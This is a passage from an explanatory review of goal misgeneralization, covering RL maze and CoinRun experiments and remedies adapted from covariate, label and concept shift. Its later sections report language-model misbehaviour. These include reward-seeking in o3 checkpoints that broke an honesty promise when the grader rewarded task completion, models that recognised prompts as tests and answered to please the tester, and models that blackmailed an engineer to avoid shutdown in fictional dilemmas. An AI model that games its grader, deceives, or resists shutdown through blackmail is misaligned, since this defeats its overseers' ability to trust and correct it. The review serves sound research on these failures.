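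The regret-based methods try to choose training levels as the adversary would. Robust prioritized level replay keeps a limited collection of the levels with the highest estimated regret. It sometimes draws new levels from the training distribution and estimates the agent's regret on them, and sometimes trains the agent on levels from the collection. ACCEL also makes small random changes to levels in the collection and keeps the altered versions with high estimated regret.

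Both methods need an estimate of regret. The practical version takes the highest return the agent has achieved in a level and subtracts its current average return in that level. The experiments also include an ideal version that uses the exact best possible return, which can be computed only because the worlds are simple.

In most cases, the adversary chose distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the training distribution, and the agents generalized correctly at shares of these levels where domain randomization failed. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, all the regret-based methods were robust when distinguishing levels made up 1 per cent of the training distribution, and some were robust at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every share above 0, down to 1 level in 100,000.

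To test how far this robustness extended, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one trained agent for each combination of training method and share of distinguishing levels. They tested it in 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels or a more advanced method found the cheese in more of these positions. Some agents followed the cheese to some positions but not others, and neither "seeks the cheese" nor "seeks the corner" accurately describes them.

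The methods also failed in some cases. Those that used the practical estimate of regret did worse as distinguishing levels became rarer, because an adversary can't replay a level it has never found. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such changes, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even with α = 0. A designer who lets the program move the cheese has to realize that the cheese's position could vary, but doesn't have to know that the agent is heading for the corner.

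In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. Estimated regret is low in levels where the agent has never done well, because its highest past return there is low, even if another policy would do much better. This is a particular problem in levels with few chests, where an agent rarely earns a high return by chance. ACCEL's greater freedom to change levels seems to have made matters worse because the estimate was misleading. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to also be better at finding high-regret levels, but this result suggests that a better search won't help if the regret estimate is poor.

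### What the definition requires

Applying the definition requires knowing the proxy goal, although using the training methods does not. A designer who hasn't thought of the corner as a goal can't calculate α or β for it. After a failure, the agent's behaviour suggests a proxy, so the category is better for explaining failures than for predicting them.

The definition also allows any reward function to be a proxy. For example, a function could give 1 point for reaching the cheese if it is in the corner, and 1 point for standing still if it is anywhere else. In the ten-cell maze, this proxy has α = 0 and β = 0.9, the same values as "reach the corner". The agent that freezes in unfamiliar mazes pursues this proxy perfectly, so its capability failure counts as goal misgeneralization. The agents-and-devices definition uses a prior over goals to avoid this problem, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues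 set no such limit.

Two further assumptions concern training. First, the designer must be able to train the agent in distinguishing levels once they are identified. This is reasonable for a simulator that can produce a wide range of situations, but less so for situations that nobody can create before deployment. Second, the reward must be right in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases, since a designer may not have considered them. If the reward function rewards reaching the corner in some rare maze, an adversary that searches for levels with high regret under that function will train the agent to go there.

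Finally, the definition leaves open how likely the failure is, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive biases out of the theory.

### When the proxy is the grader's approval

The requirement for a reliable reward is much harder to meet with language models. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where an automated grader scores each answer. A model might learn to do what the user or developer wants, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call the second tendency reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, models of either kind give the same answers.

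To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and the users or developers prefer the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If G is the grader, D is the other party and f is a style, the measure of reward-seeking is

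R(G wants f, D wants the opposite) − R(G wants the opposite, D wants f)

where R is the share of answers in style f. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues first tried changing beliefs about one party at a time, but this didn't work because models inferred one party's wishes from another's. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Making the two parties' wishes conflict removes this ambiguity. They checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

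The preferences could have been stated in the prompt, but a capable model may recognize this as a test and choose the answer it thinks the tester wants. Some models did this, including one that reasoned it should side with users because graders would reward that choice.

The researchers then applied the method to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later copies sided more with the grader, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to break an explicit promise of honesty to complete a task. A late copy broke it 87 per cent of the time if its documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9 per cent of the time if they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap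 grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the log-odds scale, which Højmark and colleagues use to compare styles that start out more or less common.

This trend may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a single attempt, made during a training course, but it is a reason not to assume that every such training run produces reward-seeking.

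The proxy-distinguishing definition fits these experiments in one respect. If the intended goal is to do what the developer wants and the proxy is to win the grader's approval, situations where the two agree are non-distinguishing and situations where they conflict are distinguishing. The invented documents put the model in a distinguishing situation, but they do so by changing the model, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues keep the policy fixed and change the levels. The definition of the shift also leaves out what a particular model tends to do, which Højmark and colleagues measure.

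The assumption that training can provide a reliable reward in distinguishing levels also fails when the proxy is the grader's approval. A model that seeks approval will behave as intended wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so a level is distinguishing only if the grader rewards something else there, which makes the reward wrong. A regret-maximizing adversary that relies on the grader would therefore find nothing to correct in a competent reward-seeker, however many levels it could create.

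When training penalizes a reward-seeking model for misjudging what the grader rewards, the model can correct that mistake and keep seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that widening the range of training situations, the usual remedy for a proxy goal, will be enough.

It is also debatable whether reward-seeking counts as goal misgeneralization. By Ngo's test, a model that breaks a promise because the real grader rewards doing so shows reward misspecification, since it still scores well on the reward it was trained on. The same tendency becomes a failure of generalization in situations that no grader covers. Højmark and colleagues point out that the grader's approval is undefined in those situations. The proxy has no definite value there either, so the situations can't be classified as distinguishing or non-distinguishing until someone specifies what the model would count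 as approval.

It is also uncertain what the proxy is. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't separate a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another aim, for example by avoiding modification. The second model would have no reason to please a grader that could no longer affect it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that doesn't require extra reasoning about means, and that several similar motivations are plausible for the same reason. Each of them would divide situations differently into distinguishing and non-distinguishing ones.

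### What training selects for

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) addresses the question of likelihood, which the shift definition leaves open, by studying how traits spread during training. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in how common a trait is to the covariance between the trait and success, measured in training by reward. In one experiment, a simple simulated policy earned reward only for a hidden quality of its actions. A second trait had no effect on reward but was correlated with this quality. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

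A simplified calculation shows how this applies to the maze. Suppose training repeats each behaviour in proportion to its average reward. Going to the cheese always earns 1 point, while going to the corner earns 1 − α on average, because the cheese is elsewhere in a share α of the mazes. If 1 run in 100 goes to the cheese at first and the rest go to the corner, the two behaviours become equally common after about 44 rounds when α is 10 per cent and about 457 rounds when α is 1 per cent. When α is 0, they never do. So a small share of mazes with the cheese away from the corner can favour the intended goal, but too weakly to matter within one training run. Real training also changes the agent's skills, which this calculation ignores.

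Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If 10,000 practice runs are divided evenly among the environments, a rule that works in only one environment gets 1,000 runs of practice when there are 10 environments, but only 10 runs when there are 1,000. A strategy that helps everywhere can benefit from all 10,000 runs in both cases, if what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

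*Physics of RL*, an earlier mathematical model, shows what such a prediction can depend on. It divides an AI model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, and assumes each kind improves with practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can come to dominate if it works better from the start, or if it is initially no better but improves faster. With more environments, it can dominate even if it is initially rarer, as long as it gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as skills specific to one environment. The mathematical model assumes that improving at a task without reasoning about reward doesn't improve the attempts that involve such reasoning. This is unrealistic, as its author concedes, because an AI model that thinks about the grader still has to write working code.

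These accounts describe which traits spread, and a trait can be a goal, a habit or a preference for double quotation marks. So they don't replace the proxy-distinguishing definition, but they help predict which proxy training will favour. More variety should weaken a narrow proxy such as "go to the corner", because α rises as the cheese appears in more places. If the proxy is the grader's approval, α stays at 0 as long as the grader gives the right reward, and according to van der Weij and colleagues' prediction, the added variety could make this proxy more common.

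## Do remedies made for each kind of shift work on proxy goals?

Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift each have a standard remedy. If a proxy-goal failure is one of these shifts, that shift's remedy should help, so we can test the classification by trying the remedies.

### Reweighting the training levels

The standard remedy for covariate shift is Shimodaira's method of weighting the training examples, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) calls importance weighting. Each example's loss is multiplied by the density ratio:

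w(x) = P_deploy(x) / P_train(x)

Inputs that are rare in training but common at deployment then count for more. The weighted loss in training equals the ordinary loss at deployment, because P_train cancels:

Σ P_train(x) × w(x) × loss(x) = Σ P_deploy(x) × loss(x)

Suppose that the cheese is outside the corner in 2 per cent of training mazes and in every deployment maze, and that the mazes are otherwise alike. Each training maze with the cheese outside the corner then has a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and every other training maze has a weight of 0. A corner-seeking agent that loses 1 point in each maze with the cheese outside the corner has an average training loss of 0.02 without weights, which training might leave uncorrected. With weights, its average loss is 50 × 0.02 = 1. Perfect training would rule out this agent even without weights, so weighting helps here only because real training is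 imperfect.

The cost is that most of the data no longer counts:

| Share of distinguishing mazes in training | Weight of each | Number in 100,000 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 | 10,000 |
| 2 per cent | 50 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 | 100 |
| None | Undefined | 0 |

*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that with large weights, the result can depend on a few training examples or even one. Shimodaira proposed raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which makes training more stable but weakens the correction. If 90 per cent of deployment mazes are distinguishing, the weights are 45 for distinguishing mazes and about 0.1 for the rest, and distinguishing mazes carry 90 per cent of the total weight. Taking the square root of each weight reduces that share to 30 per cent.

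In the original experiment, the cheese was always in the corner, so the weight would be 1 divided by 0. *Mandoline* (2021) calls this kind of problem "support shift", a term that also covers the milder case in which training contains only a few of the relevant examples. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops a method for ratios with no upper limit, which much of the earlier work had excluded. But the method still needs the ratio to exist, and it doesn't for mazes that had no chance of occurring in training.

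Weighting can also help to choose between trained agents. In 1,000 held-out mazes, of which 20 are distinguishing, the corner-seeking agent succeeds 98 per cent of the time. If the distinguishing mazes get all the weight, it scores 0. If none of the 1,000 mazes is distinguishing, both the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking agents score 100 per cent under any weighting. Covariate shift describes the change equally well in both cases, but weighting works only if the training distribution contains evidence about the goal.

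### Correcting for how common each target is

For label shift, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) estimates how often each target occurs in deployment from an existing predictor's answers on unlabelled deployment inputs. The method also needs a confusion matrix, which records how often the predictor gives each answer for each true target.

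In the earlier example of the clinic, 80 per cent of ill patients and 20 per cent of healthy ones cough. Suppose a simple predictor calls everyone who coughs ill, and during the epidemic it does so for 44 per cent of patients. If q is the new share of ill patients, then

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.44

so q is 0.4. Since 10 per cent of patients were ill in training, ill patients now get a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and healthy ones a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. A predictor retrained with these weights gives a coughing patient a 73 per cent chance of being ill, which is correct.

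The original predictor can be quite inaccurate, as long as its confusion matrix is invertible, meaning that its answers carry enough information to recover the frequencies. If the predictor is nearly uninformative, inverting the matrix can amplify small errors, as *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) points out. If the predictor called 51 per cent of ill patients and 49 per cent of healthy ones ill, an error of 1 percentage point in the observed share would change the estimate of q by 50 points.

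The method also requires every target that occurs at deployment to have occurred in training. If the target is the cell with the cheese, nine of the ten cells violate this condition, and their weights are again undefined. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) studies continuous targets. The weight there is also a ratio that depends only on the target, so the same problem would arise.

Lipton and colleagues also detect label shift by checking whether the frequencies of the predictor's answers have changed. In the maze, this test could miss the shift, because a predictor trained only on corner mazes may answer "corner" every time, even after the cheese has moved. The frequencies of its answers would then be unchanged.

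Adding a few distinguishing mazes makes the method possible in principle. If 2 per cent of training mazes have the cheese in one of the other nine cells, with each cell used equally often, each of those cells gets a weight of 45. But even for a perfect predictor, the theorem that bounds the error of Lipton and colleagues' estimate would then apply only with more than about 320 million labelled mazes, though the method may work with far fewer.

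This remedy also has a more basic problem. Correcting for frequencies helps when the input leaves the answer uncertain, as a cough does, but the image of the maze shows exactly where the cheese is. An agent that uses only the walls could learn from the new frequencies that all ten cells are equally likely, but it would then have to guess, and it would find the cheese 10 per cent of the time, as it already does by going to the corner. To do better, the agent needs to respond to the cheese, which it can't learn to do from the frequencies.

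### New labels

If the relation between input and target has changed, the old labels are out of date and somebody has to supply new ones. For an agent, a new label is information about what the intended goal requires in a particular situation, such as a reward, a demonstration, or a person's choice between two runs.

New labels do work on proxy goals, but for a different reason than in concept shift. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, they trained one agent with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, and it generalized to coins anywhere in the level. Rewards in that part of the level were enough because the original ones were right but did not distinguish the coin from the end of the level. In the bank's case of concept shift, the old labels were wrong, and new labels for domestic payments would not help the bank estimate the new fraud rate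 for foreign ones.

Such labels help only in situations where the goals conflict, and somebody has to produce those situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that other assumptions may be necessary if nobody can do so before deployment. One option is to let the agent ask somebody after deployment.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

An agent that asks for help has to know when to ask. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface. If it later finds a vase there, it can't tell from its training whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Plaut wants agents to recognize such situations, ask a supervisor, and act cautiously until help arrives.

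He describes two CoinRun studies of this approach that he supervised, a preliminary one by Tu Trinh and others (2024) and a follow-up by Pavel Czempin and others (2026). The researchers started with an agent that got the coin in roughly 95 per cent of training levels, then moved the coin. At each step, the agent could continue or ask a mentor, which was another agent trained on levels with the coin moved. The mentor could hand back control in the first study, but in the follow-up it took over for the rest of the level.

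The researchers compared several rules for asking, and varied how readily each rule asked. Their baseline was to choose at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. If the agent alone averaged 8.2 points and the mentor 9.6, roughly the range in the follow-up's results, asking in half the levels would average 8.9. A useful rule has to score higher than this with the same number of requests.

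The two best rules, MaxProb and Heuristic, were simple. Under MaxProb, the agent asks for help when it gives no action a high enough probability. Under Heuristic, it asks with the same small probability q at every step. More sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than the random baseline. These included Ensemble, which relies on disagreement between several networks, and SVDD, which learns a boundary around familiar data.

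Heuristic works because an agent that has missed the coin tends to spend longer in the level. If q is 0.005, the agent asks for help in about 22 per cent of levels that last 50 steps and over 99 per cent of those that last 1,000. Plaut points out that this is useful only because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If reaching the wall killed the agent, help would come too late. He describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

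Plaut suspects that the detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those they usually have to detect. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, a coin 4 pixels wide covers at most 0.4 per cent of the area. The obstacles cover far more, and they are new in every level. When the coin is off the screen, the image may be one that could have occurred in training, in which case no detector could flag it. The clearest sign that the coin has moved is an end wall with no coin beside it, but the agent has already passed the coin by the time it sees that wall.

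Detectors that use the agent's internal state have another disadvantage. In the 2024 study, they triggered requests for help only after the agent had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin, since training had not required the agent to track the coin separately from the wall.

An input can also be unfamiliar without creating any conflict between the intended and proxy goals. A detector may rate a green sky as much more unusual than a moved coin, but the sky's color doesn't change where the agent should go. Calling the failure a shift in the inputs therefore suggests looking for unusual situations, but how unusual a situation is gives little indication of whether the two goals conflict there.

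Sometimes researchers can look for the proxy directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policy is a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that people can read. In one small grid world, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Reading the tree was enough to see that the agent had learned to solve this one layout rather than to find the goal in general. This method doesn't require testing the agent on unfamiliar inputs, but it only works if the policy is small enough to read.

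### Looking for what stays the same

Invariant prediction is a remedy for spurious correlations. It uses labelled data from several environments and keeps only the features whose relation to the target is the same in all of them. Suppose one maze generator puts the cheese in the corner 95 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent. Entering the corner then earns a reward at different rates in the two sets of mazes, while reaching the cheese always earns a reward, so the method would reject the corner and keep the cheese.

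So the method requires at least two training environments that differ in how well the proxy works, and the data must be labeled by environment. If both generators always use the corner, both relations are perfectly stable and nothing in the method favors the cheese, even if the walls, the floor or the enemies vary.

In 2020, Amy Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning for environments that share an underlying task but differ in what the agent observes. The agent there must ignore irrelevant observations, which is easier to define than choosing between two goals that training rewards equally. Results for related methods are discouraging even in ordinary prediction. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, cite earlier work in which methods for generalizing to new environments hardly improved on plain training for image data.

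Invariant prediction is better suited to proxy goals than importance weighting in one respect, because it is designed to identify the unreliable feature instead of only giving some examples more weight. But both methods get their information from levels where the cheese is not in the corner.

### Keeping several reward hypotheses

If the training data fit more than one goal, a learner can keep several and choose among them later. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in CoinRun with a proprietary method called ACE. They first trained an ordinary agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the far right. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, for 50 steps each, without receiving rewards or any information about them.

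ACE compared these new images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two hypotheses about the reward. One corresponded to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end. The researchers then made two agents. One maximized the average of the two hypothetical rewards. For the other, a person looked at one high-scoring image for each hypothesis and chose the correct hypothesis. That agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with the coin moved, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

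| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50 per cent |
| Ordinary training | 59.13 per cent |
| Maximizes the average of both hypotheses | 65.42 per cent |
| Uses the hypothesis a person chose | 71.70 per cent |

These figures come from 50,000 new levels. The first row is a baseline, since an agent that ignores the coin still often runs into it. Ordinary training raised that rate by only 3.63 percentage points, perhaps because the agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The last agent also turned back for coins that the ordinary agent left behind.

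Armstrong and colleagues overstate this result by presenting it as a solution to the CoinRun problem. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and they tested the method in only one game. They also say the agent used no new reward information. This is true of the agent that maximized the average, but the person's choice is information about the goal, even if only a single bit.

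The result nevertheless shows that unlabelled deployment levels can reveal that there are two candidate goals, although, as the impossibility theorems imply, they can't reveal which one the designer intended. Averaging the candidates also helps in CoinRun because an agent can get the coin and then run to the end. But in the ten-cell maze, with time for only one dead end, the cheese and the corner would each be worth half a point, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either. A person also can't choose the intended goal if it isn't among the hypotheses.

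One bit could make such a difference, which suggests that the agent lacked information about the goal more than skill or experience. None of the three categories covers that lack of information.

### Feedback and instructions from language models

Language models already contain much information about what people usually want, so they might supply what is missing. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tested this in the maze with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1, where the cheese never moved, to 10.

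They paused training two thirds of the way through and showed GPT-4 some of the agent's runs. When they asked how the agent might fail elsewhere, GPT-4 pointed out in 80 per cent of queries that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, used GPT-4 to compare 1,800 pairs of runs, and trained a reward model on those comparisons. They used this reward model to continue training the agent in the original mazes.

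The agent did better in test mazes than an ordinarily trained one for seven of the ten region sizes, with the largest gain at size 4, and about the same for the other three, including size 1. Each region size seems to have had only one agent of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But the agent didn't improve at size 1 because it trained only in mazes with the cheese in the corner, even though the reward model had learned from mazes with the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese is always in the corner, a model that rewards reaching the cheese rewards the same runs as one that rewards reaching the corner. Better feedback can't correct a proxy goal if the agent receives it only in levels that don't distinguish that goal from the intended one.

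In 77 per cent of cases, GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese, though it could solve only 10 per cent of the mazes itself. Nait El Barj and Sautory take this as a sign that a model can supervise a task it can't do. However, half the paths they tested reached the cheese, so guessing would have been right half the time.

An agent that is told its goal still has to learn what the description refers to. Dorn et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied a simple environment in which they could specify some goals explicitly and not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often couldn't explain the choice. They suspect that subtle features of the environment determined which goal an agent pursued. A language model can also fail to follow instructions it understands. Gopher asked a question when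 given an expression with no unknown variables, even though its instructions covered that case.

### Teaching reasons to a language model

Experiments with more recent language models test whether training should resemble the situations in which a model fails. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had found that models from several developers sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude 4's bad behavior mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats, whereas the dilemmas required the model to use software tools on its own.

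The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas, so researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced one and didn't misbehave. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data.

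Training on 3 million tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) of chats that looked much less like the tests worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. In these chats, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. The resulting model also did better on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas had improved results on the tests but not on such audits. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

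In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, along with stories about well-behaved AIs. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

These experiments don't establish that the models had a proxy goal. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations safety training didn't cover, the model relied on expectations from its original training text and treated the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

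Moving from chats to acting with tools changes the inputs, so it looks like covariate shift. The usual remedy would give the most weight to training examples that resemble the new situations, but here the examples that resembled them least were the most efficient. What the responses taught mattered more than this resemblance. The advice worked only after Claude rewrote it to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the same kind of chats left the misbehaviour rate at 19 per cent.
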